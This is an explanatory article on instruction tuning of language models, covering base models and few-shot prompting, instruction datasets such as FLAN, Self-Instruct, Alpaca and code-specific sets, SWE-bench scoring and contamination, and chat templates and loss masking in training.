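# Instruction tuning of language models and its role in coding agents

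## Base models, commands and coding agents

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on pairs of instructions and desired responses, so that the model carries out a command instead of just continuing the text. It is one of the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It is also used to build coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results.

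### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To produce text, a program picks one of these, appends it to the run and calls the model again. During pretraining, developers show the model a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, they minimise

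$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the parameters. A model with this training and no other is a base model.

The objective does not distinguish a request from any other sentence. The prompt "Write a function that reverses a list" could appear in several kinds of document. On an exercise sheet, the next line is probably another exercise. In a forum post, the next text may be a reply asking what the poster has tried so far, and in a tutorial it is the function. A base model spreads its probability over all of these continuations and may produce any of them.

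OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020, could continue a request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. Given a short Python function and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Fortune (2022) reported that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce only more phrases of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 answered the Python question about half the time. The model was therefore able to answer, but users had no reliable way to make it do so.

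### Getting work out of a base model

Before tuning became common, people got around this by writing the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the output they wanted. DAMAS, a group at Université Laval, describes two examples in its notes on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. To get a summary, the user put "TL;DR" after an article, let the model generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. To get a translation, the user wrote lines like "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with an English sentence and an equals sign. For the list function, a programmer could type `def reverse_list(items):` and let the model write the body, since a function body follows such a line in most files.

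The other method was to put worked examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) set the usual terms for it. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, which was 10 to 100 in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The older alternative was to fine-tune a separate model for each task, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

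Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in a few-shot prompt or recognises one it learned in pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, took the second view, at least for the cases they studied. They found zero-shot prompts that did significantly better than few-shot ones, and concluded that the examples mostly help to locate a task the model has already learned. The better zero-shot results would be hard to explain if the model were learning the task from the examples.

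Researchers still use few-shot prompting. The 2026 paper *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared base models with their tuned versions. It gave the base models three question-and-answer pairs before each test question, because base models do not reliably follow instructions without examples, and gave the tuned models only the question.

### What instruction tuning adds

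Instruction tuning moves the burden from the prompt to the parameters. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define it as follows. Given k pairs of an instruction a and a response b, one adjusts the parameters to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(b_j \mid a_j)$$

Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, with two differences. Every training text is now a request followed by a good response, and only the response's tokens count towards the loss. Fixed markers, called the chat template, separate the request from the response. Hewitt and colleagues' intuition is that the model learns to treat the request as something to act on, so that "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" no longer leads to "Give me a recipe for cake", and also learns what sort of text counts as a desirable response.

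Instruction tuning is one use of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given outputs. It usually comes after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues followed that order to build InstructGPT from GPT-3. They first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstrations that hired labelers had written. The labelers then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score outputs.

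The added steps took far less compute than pretraining, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. The supervised step took 4.9 and the final model 60. Yet labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%. The second comparison is fairer because serious users of GPT-3 were already writing such prompts. Both figures reflect supervised training and reinforcement learning together, so they don't show the effect of the supervised step alone.

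That distinction is easy to lose because usage varies. *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning*, a 2025 conference tutorial by Zhang, Lou and colleagues, uses the term for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization (training on which of two responses people prefer) and reinforcement learning. Everything after pretraining is usually called post-training. It is safer to keep "instruction tuning" for the supervised step, since otherwise readers can mistake an effect of reinforcement learning for an effect of the supervised examples.

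Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, so a recent base model may have been trained on many requests paired with responses before any tuning starts. GPT-3's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 base model will respond to a command. Because of this mixing, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining.

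### A coding agent at work

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes coding agents as systems built on language models that read files, write and execute code, and invoke command-line tools. It dates the first ones to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. In a coding agent, a program called the harness supplies the model's prompts and tools, executes its actions and returns the results.

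This example uses a real bug, but the agent's run is invented. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `kernS` turns a string into a formula. It used to crash on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it read the variable `kern` before giving it a value. Suppose a developer gives an agent a failing test that passes this string to `kernS`.

The model's first output is a tool call, a structured message that requests an action from the harness, in this case printing the file that contains `kernS`. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the model's input. The function sets `kern` only inside an `if` block but always reads it afterwards. With its next tool call, the model inserts `kern = None` at the top of the function, and then it requests a test run. The test fails again with a different error, because Python cannot search for `None` inside a string. The harness adds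 this error to the input, and the model moves the faulty line into the `if` block, where `kern` always has a value. This time the test passes. The model writes a short closing message without a tool call, and the harness ends the run.

At every step here, the model is still predicting the next token of a text that grows as the work goes on, but the text has to take a particular form. A model that responded to the failed test with a forum discussion of the error would stop the run, however well it understood SymPy.

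### SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 and pass@K

Researchers have mostly measured coding agents on tasks like this one. The `kernS` bug comes from the best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Each task is based on a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After the run, the agent's code must pass two sets of tests: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both times, which catch damage to other parts of the program.

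The original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks. One test required the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 33.2% of the 500 with the best harness OpenAI tried.

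The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved with one attempt. Pass@K is the share solved at least once in K attempts, and the two can be very far apart. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p at 0.2 and K at 20, that comes to almost 99%. Pass@1 is closer to what a user experiences, while pass@K better indicates what the model is capable of at all. Someone with a verifier (a program, usually a test suite, that tells good attempts from bad ones) can make practical use of that capability by generating many attempts and keeping one that passes.

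A large base model can compete with its tuned version when each gets many attempts at a problem. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports pass@20, the share of problems solved in at least one of 20 attempts, on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA3 reached 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Both had eight worked examples in the prompt, so the base model did not have to work from an instruction alone. On the harder Math-500, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA3 scored 29.0% as a base model and 67.2% after tuning, but the gap narrowed with size, and above 70 billion parameters base models were competitive. These results do not show that a large base model is as good as a tuned one on the first try.

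Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since come close to 100%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave every model the same minimal harness, with a command line as its only tool. Claude Opus 5 led the company's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on September 1, 2026 with 97.0%, using about 1.1 million tokens and nearly ten minutes per task. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

It is hard to say how much of that 97% is skill. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. They judged that 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Yet the leading model fails only 15 tasks in the whole benchmark. Either the engineers were too strict, or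 models now pass tests that the issue text gives them no fair way to pass. OpenAI found some support for the second explanation, since every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026, after an audit estimated that roughly 30% of the Pro tasks were broken.

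Passing the tests is also easier than satisfying the people who maintain a project. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers whether they would accept patches written by AI. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, even after METR adjusted for maintainers accepting only 68% of the original human fixes.

I would not throw the benchmark out over this.

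The scores are still useful for comparing a model in the same harness before and after a stage of training, because both versions are tested on the same faulty tasks and share the same pretraining. They are much weaker evidence of how well an agent would do on a new project.

These results raise two questions, the first of which is what tuning changes in the model. OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues also found evidence for this view. They measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases, and its tuned version in 77.4%. The small LLaMA3 model's large gain on Math-500,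 even with 20 attempts allowed, fits this view less well.

A finished coding agent's score does not show how much of its ability comes from instruction tuning, because the base model's knowledge, the harness and reinforcement learning also contribute. A base model usually fails when someone puts it straight into an agent harness, but that alone does not show how much it knows about fixing code. The harness also affects the score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

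## Collecting and writing the instruction examples

Instruction tuning needs thousands of requests, each with a good response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired people to write these pairs, which few university groups could afford. Researchers elsewhere began with their field's existing labelled datasets. Later they had language models write the pairs, and for programming they used public code.

### Existing datasets rewritten as commands

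A single template can turn a whole dataset into instruction examples. A translation dataset might pair "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." Adding "Please translate this sentence to French:" before the English sentence turns the pair into an instruction and a response. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this with 62 public datasets. They wrote ten templates for each, including up to three that reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review that expresses a given opinion. They then tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google base model on the combined examples, which took about 60 hours on 128 chip cores, and named the result FLAN.

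"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for types of task it had not been tuned on. The paper sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out one whole cluster at a time. To test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the paper tuned a fresh copy of the base model without any dataset from that cluster. It also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar.

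With no examples in its prompt, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts slightly overstate FLAN's advantage, because Wei and colleagues used whichever template had done best on a separate set of labelled examples. The two models also had different pretraining, so FLAN's own base model is a better comparison. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) reports that FLAN improved on the base model's zero-shot results on 21 of the 25 datasets.

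On TriviaQA, the base model scored 18.4% zero-shot and 55.1% with ten solved examples in the prompt, while FLAN scored 55.0% from an instruction alone. Tuning raised the score about as much as the examples did, and apparently added no knowledge. But on the first part of ANLI, a natural language inference test where guessing scores 33.3%, five examples did not help the base model (39.6% without them, 39.0% with them), while FLAN averaged 47.7%. Tuning helped least on sentence-completion tasks. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven, presumably because a base model already completes sentences without an instruction.

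Task variety mattered most. Average scores on three held-out task clusters rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, and were still rising at seven clusters, the most they tried. Only the sentiment cluster added almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by nearly 10%, but extra templates for the same dataset made hardly any difference.

The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity. That can't be a general rule, because other groups soon improved smaller models with similar data.

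Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered, since training on many tasks might have been enough. They tuned one copy of the model on bare inputs and outputs, so that "The dog runs." was paired directly with its French translation. This copy averaged 37.3 over four held-out task clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. Part of that gap arose because nothing in this copy's training inputs identified the task. Another copy was trained with a label such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" before each input, and it averaged 47.0 when the test prompts also carried labels. Natural-language instructions therefore seem to add about 8 points over labels.

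*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) came out a month after FLAN and described T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. Thirty-six contributors responded to an open call and wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. They were encouraged to be inventive. One template is written in the voice of an administrator of the website Quora, who may merge two posts if their questions are the same and asks whether to merge a given pair. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size, and tuning improved even a 3-billion-parameter version.

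T0 also benefited from extra templates. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and made results on 7 of them less dependent on the wording of the test prompt. Sanh and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference from FLAN: T0's prompts varied more in length and style, and its base model had a different design and pretraining objective. They did not test which one is right.

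*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) took the approach furthest, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Its 88 contributors had to define each task fully, so the average definition is 57 words long, compared with 8 in FLAN. They also added examples of right and wrong outputs. Contributors and reviewers usually passed a task back and forth four to six times over several days, which shows that the effort in this method goes into writing clear instructions, since the data already exist.

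Wang and colleagues scored models with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording an output reproduces in the same order. An 11-billion-parameter model tuned on 757 of the tasks scored 62.0 on 119 unseen English tasks, against 52.1 for the much larger InstructGPT. The smaller model had been trained on instructions in exactly this layout, so the comparison favours it. For deciding where to spend effort, the more useful result is that scores kept climbing as the number of training tasks grew but stopped improving after only 64 examples per task. A model with fewer than 3 billion parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 48.4 of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128.

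These collections have an obvious gap as training data for a coding assistant. Sanh and colleagues excluded programming languages from their pool, and Wang and colleagues note that the outputs in their dataset tend to be short. A model tuned only on such data is trained far more to choose labels and copy phrases than to write programs.

### Pairs written by a model

People who write instructions tend to write the tasks they already know. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 invent the tasks instead, starting from 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. The procedure has four steps:

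1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and have it continue with new ones.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Generate an input and an output. For most tasks the input comes first. For classification the answer comes first, because GPT-3 otherwise favours one answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote sentences without any.
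4. Discard an instruction if its ROUGE-L similarity to any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more, along with those that mention images or are too long or short. The rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 inputs and outputs. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the outputs acceptable. Everything was right in only 54% of the examples. Training GPT-3 on its own output still raised its score on the 119 English test tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions* from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT.

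The jump looks less dramatic given that untuned GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on the same 119 tasks in the earlier paper, where the prompt included a definition and two solved examples. It scored 6.8 when given only the definition, usually producing irrelevant, repetitive text and failing to stop at the right point. Much of what the model learned from the 82,000 flawed examples was probably how to produce an answer in the right form and then stop, which wrong answers can teach nearly as well as right ones.

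In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the procedure and used a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write the examples. It produced 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500, about a cent per pair. Tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared responses from the tuned model, Alpaca, and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's response 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

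That near tie drew attention, but it came from a small set of everyday requests such as e-mails and social media posts. Alpaca also learned to give short answers from its teacher's outputs, and it made up facts more often than the teacher did. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs, which included Alpaca's training data, to develop competing models. This was one reason the group ruled out commercial use.

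Open models avoid that restriction but can be slow. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 seeds with LLaMA 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and its first phase took about 20 days to produce 15,000 instructions.

Developers can also control what kinds of instructions the model writes. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) includes a prompt that asks for 50 new instructions about the format of a response. A Python function must be able to check whether a response follows each one, so the prompt rules out instructions about style, such as answering in metaphors. Developers can then discard responses that break an instruction without anyone having to read them.

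### Pairs made for code

Code Alpaca, the first well-known dataset for programming, used the same recipe as Self-Instruct (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*). Models asked for programming tasks tend to produce easy, familiar ones, so later methods tried to make the tasks harder or less predictable.

Evol-Instruct makes them harder by rewriting. Luo and colleagues used it in 2023 to build WizardCoder, starting from Code Alpaca's roughly 20,000 tasks. Their prompt tells a model to make a task more difficult in one of several ways, such as adding a constraint, requiring more steps of reasoning or setting a tighter limit on time or memory. An invented example could begin with "Write a function that reverses a list." A first rewrite adds a constraint: "Reverse the list in place, without creating a second list." A second requires more thought: "Reverse only the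 items from position i to position j, in place, and raise an error if the positions are invalid." The model then writes the response to the new task:

```python
def reverse_part(items, i, j):
    if not 0 <= i <= j < len(items):
        raise ValueError("invalid positions")
    while i < j:
        items[i], items[j] = items[j], items[i]
        i += 1
        j -= 1
```

A few rounds of this turn one exercise into several of increasing difficulty. They can also produce contradictory tasks, such as one that demands a new list but forbids using any extra memory. Every task derived from this example is also still about reversing a list.

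OSS-Instruct, the method behind Magicoder (also 2023), gets its variety from real programs. It shows a model a few lines of open-source code and asks for a programming task inspired by them. Suppose the lines are these:

```python
if line.startswith("#"):
    continue
key, value = line.split("=", 1)
```

The model might write: "A settings file has one `name = value` pair per line, and lines starting with `#` are comments. Write a function that returns the settings and the set of names that occur more than once." It also writes the solution:

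```python
def read_settings(text):
    settings, repeated = {}, set()
    for line in text.splitlines():
        line = line.strip()
        if not line or line.startswith("#"):
            continue
        name, value = line.split("=", 1)
        name = name.strip()
        if name in settings:
            repeated.add(name)
        settings[name] = value.strip()
    return settings, repeated
```

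The snippet is only a source of ideas and need not appear in the solution. A model asked just for "a programming task" would seldom produce one about duplicate names in a settings file.

Magicoder still relied on an OpenAI model to write its pairs. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) adapts the method so that a base model can write its own pairs, with 21 worked examples in the prompt. Its seeds are Python functions with written descriptions. The base model first lists the programming concepts in a function, which for the settings reader might be string splitting, dictionaries and duplicate detection. It then writes a task from those concepts rather than from the code, which makes the task less likely to closely resemble the original function. The task's difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and type (function, class or whole program) are chosen at random.

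Evol-Instruct and OSS-Instruct both raised scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. WizardCoder solved 57.3% of the problems at the first attempt (pass@1), compared with 33.6% for its base model, StarCoder. Training on about 75,000 OSS-Instruct pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama from 37.8% to 60.4%, and further training on Evol-Instruct data raised it to 70.7%. The last gain suggests that the two methods produce examples that help in different ways. Pass@1 alone can't show whether the models learned to program better or just to present what they already knew.

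OctoPack, which Muennighoff and colleagues released in 2023, builds its examples from changes programmers have already made to code, so no model has to write them. When programmers save a change to a shared project, they attach a short message, and the project's history keeps the code before and after. A message such as "Skip comment lines when reading settings" becomes the instruction, the old code its input and the new code the response. The researchers collected about four terabytes of such changes in 350 programming languages. Most messages make poor instructions ("fix", "update", "more work"), so the researchers kept only changes whose message read like a command and matched the edit, less than a thousandth of the total.

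These pairs resemble an agent's work more closely than the others do, because they teach a model to change part of the existing code and leave the rest alone. But they show only the finished edit. Only recorded agent runs include the search for the right file and the failed tests along the way.

### Many examples or a few good ones

Self-Instruct worked even though nearly half its data was wrong, so a much smaller set of good data might be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this in *LIMA* (2023) by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs, mostly answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, which they selected for quality and a consistent style. Human judges found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format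 to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tuned open models on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output, much as Alpaca was tuned on output from text-davinci-003. Crowd workers at first rated the tuned models as competitive with ChatGPT. On targeted tests, though, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more than its ability. Switching to a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

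Despite their contrasting titles, both papers found that general-purpose pairs mostly change how a model answers. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that tuning can cost less, while Gudibande and colleagues took it as a reason to distrust judges who go by how an answer reads. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) describes support for the shared finding from Lin and colleagues, who compared models before and after tuning and found that most changes in token probabilities concerned stylistic words such as connectives.

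These results don't show that 1,000 pairs are enough for a coding model. LIMA's judges rated prose, and a pleasant style doesn't help a program pass its tests. Imitation did help on tasks that the data covered heavily, and a developer of a coding model would make sure the data covered coding heavily.

A model tuned on a small set can also overfit, meaning that it begins to memorise its training examples. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, tuned models on LIMA's 1,000 pairs in two ways. The standard method counts only the response's tokens towards the loss, while the other also counts the instruction's. The standard method fitted the training examples more closely but predicted the responses in a different instruction set less well. Counting the instruction's tokens reduced this overfitting, and Shi found it most useful for small sets and for sets with long instructions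 and short responses, such as Code Alpaca.

Selecting good examples from a large pool requires a definition of "good". *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) scores seed instructions. Instructions to write a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) or sort numbers scored low, while one to write a recommendation letter scored high. A developer who kept only the top-scoring seeds would lose many of those closest to programming.

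Alajrami and colleagues tested how clean the instructions have to be. They took 122,806 pairs from three public sets and damaged the instructions in six ways, such as deleting, shuffling or misspelling a quarter of the words, but left the inputs and responses intact. They then tuned four base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on mixtures in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions were damaged.

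Damaging the training instructions barely affected the models' scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 75.8% before tuning, 78.1% after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6% after tuning on instructions that were all damaged. When the test instructions were damaged too, these scores were 68.5%, 71.4% and 72.8%. The smaller Qwen model stayed at about 74% on the clean test whatever it trained on. In a separate run, the researchers shuffled all the words in every training instruction. The 8-billion-parameter Llama then scored 58.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 56.0% after clean training, a difference within the normal variation.

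This is limited evidence, because the main tests put three to eight solved examples in the prompt, and a model can work out the task from those without reading the instruction. FLAN, which had no solved examples in its prompts, did depend on the wording of its training data. Some of the noisy-test results are also hard to believe. One model's mathematics score fell from 79.9% to 12.5% when a quarter of the test instructions were damaged, then rose to 42.7% when all of them were. That looks more like a quirk of the scoring than an effect of noise.

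The study supports spending little effort on removing typos and clumsy phrasing from training instructions. Losing a word that carries the meaning is more serious. When deletion turned a test question about which sentence has the correct adjective order into "Which has the correct adjective", the tuned model got it wrong. In a coding task, a dropped "not" or a wrong function name would cause the same problem.

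### How bad data shows itself

Models trained on narrowly phrased instructions do worse when the prompt is worded differently. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a model trained only on task definitions scored 45.0 when the test prompt contained a definition and 31.1 when it contained one solved example instead. A model trained on single examples scored 43.9 on examples and 22.1 on definitions. Training on definitions and examples together largely removed the problem. T0 scored 32.3 on these tasks, barely above a comparable untuned model at 30.2, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of the long task definitions was to blame. A coding model tuned only on tidy one-sentence exercises could likewise struggle with a rambling bug report.

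Wrong code is harder to spot because it usually looks like correct code. The filters in Self-Instruct compare wording and length, so a wrong answer passes as easily as a correct one. Running the code is a better check. A developer can have the model write tests along with each solution and discard pairs that fail. This still misses errors in cases the model didn't consider. For example, the `read_settings` function above crashes on any line without an equals sign. The task doesn't say how to handle such a line, and a model that overlooked the case in its solution may well overlook it in the tests.

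Test problems duplicated in the training data raise scores without making the model better. The usual check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark, and then score the model separately on the test items with no match. Wei and colleagues did this for FLAN's pretraining data, using runs of about 13 words. In four benchmarks, almost every item matched, mostly just in the background passage, and too few unmatched items remained for a reliable comparison. FLAN did more than 1% worse on the unmatched items in only two of the other benchmarks. Both test text completion, where training on the original sentence could help directly.

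This check is less reliable for data written by models. If a model rewrites a HumanEval problem with new names and one more constraint, the result may share no long run of words with the original but still reveal the solution. Methods that start from public code have a similar problem, since public repositories contain copies of benchmark solutions. The clearest warning of contamination is a large gain on one well-known benchmark with little change on newly written problems of the same kind.

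## Formatting the examples and training the model

Each example in an instruction dataset has two strings, an instruction and a response, but a language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input. A program therefore joins the two strings and marks where each begins.

### The chat template

Suppose the instruction is "Write a Python expression for the list `items` in reverse order" and the response is `items[::-1]`. The sequence contains three messages, each with an opening marker and an end-of-turn marker. The first is the system message, where developers put standing instructions (here "Answer with code only"). The second is the user's message, which contains the instruction, and the third is the assistant's message, which contains the response.

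The markers are special tokens, separate from those for ordinary words, so a user who types "assistant" does not open an assistant message. When someone uses the tuned model, the program running it sends the sequence up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's message. The model continues from there, and the program stops generation when the model produces an end-of-turn marker.

A template can also turn a model's written-out reasoning on or off, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes. The training examples have to show both modes. In the data for *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model, the prompt ends with an opening reasoning tag if the response includes reasoning and with an empty reasoning block if it doesn't. The model learns to reason after the opening tag and to answer directly after the empty block.

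Some template rules matter mainly for agents. Nemotron 3 Nano's template keeps the model's earlier reasoning through a series of tool calls and drops it when the user sends a new message. It also puts tool calls in XML-style tags, so the model has to escape fewer characters. In JSON, a common alternative, a quotation mark inside code becomes `\"` and a line break becomes `\n`, so a model that rewrites a 50-line function must get dozens of these right. Between XML-style tags, the model can write most code unchanged.

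### The loss on one response

The model processes the whole training sequence in one pass and computes, at each position, a probability for the token that actually comes next. The loss mask, written m, is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for all others. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With the mask set to 1 on the response alone, this is −log p(response | instruction) divided by the number of response tokens. Suppose the example response has three tokens, with these probabilities before the update:

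| Response token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| `items` | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| `[::-1]` | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| end-of-turn marker | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The right-hand column adds up to 2.303, so the mean loss is about 0.77. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, which is the model's chance of producing exactly this response, and −log 0.1 is also 2.303. Lowering the loss therefore makes the whole response more likely.

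The second token, `[::-1]`, adds the most to the loss. Perhaps the model gave a higher probability to `.reverse()`, which reverses the list in place and returns nothing. Raising the probability of `[::-1]` from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the mean loss to 0.54. Raising the probability of the end-of-turn marker from 0.8 to 1 would lower the mean loss by only 0.07.

To make the change, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss, and takes a step in the opposite direction:

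$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For the token that appears in the training response, the derivative of −log p with respect to its score is p − 1, so the upward push on that score is proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.75 for `[::-1]`, which had a probability of 0.25, and 0.2 for the end marker, which had a probability of 0.8. Improbable tokens get the strongest push whether or not they are right, so a surprising bug in a training response can affect the model more than the correct code around it.

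One update normally covers a batch of examples. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which tunes two models on the OSS-Instruct coding pairs, averages the loss over all the tokens that count toward it. A 300-token program then has a hundred times the weight of the three-token response above. Averaging within each response first would weight them equally.

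### Whether the instruction should count

Most recipes set the mask to 0 for everything before the response. The user and the developer supply that text when the model is in use, so the model doesn't need to produce it. If included, that text would also dominate the loss in an example like this one, where the messages and markers before the response take up perhaps 25 tokens and the response only three. The model still reads the masked tokens and uses them to predict the response.

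The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) calls this masking common practice and counts only the assistant's reasoning and final answer toward the loss. Training on recorded agent runs usually masks tool results too, because the harness writes them. Published token totals can therefore overstate how much text a model learned to produce. For example, the 3.4 billion tokens that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists for its instruction tuning include the masked prompts.

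Training can also count the instruction's tokens in the loss, which Shi calls instruction modelling. The overfitting results on LIMA come from a wider comparison of the two objectives. Shi trained models on seven instruction datasets and tested them on 18 standard language tasks and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges pairs of responses. When Shi varied the number of examples but kept instructions ten times as long as responses, the gain from instruction modelling was still largest for small sets, so that advantage was not just an effect of short responses.

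Shi found less overfitting when the model was trained on the instructions too, both on LIMA and on two other datasets. The measurements covered only the response tokens, so the instructions did not distort the comparison. A plausible reason for the result is that the model soon memorises short responses, and adding the instruction gives it more text to fit in every example.

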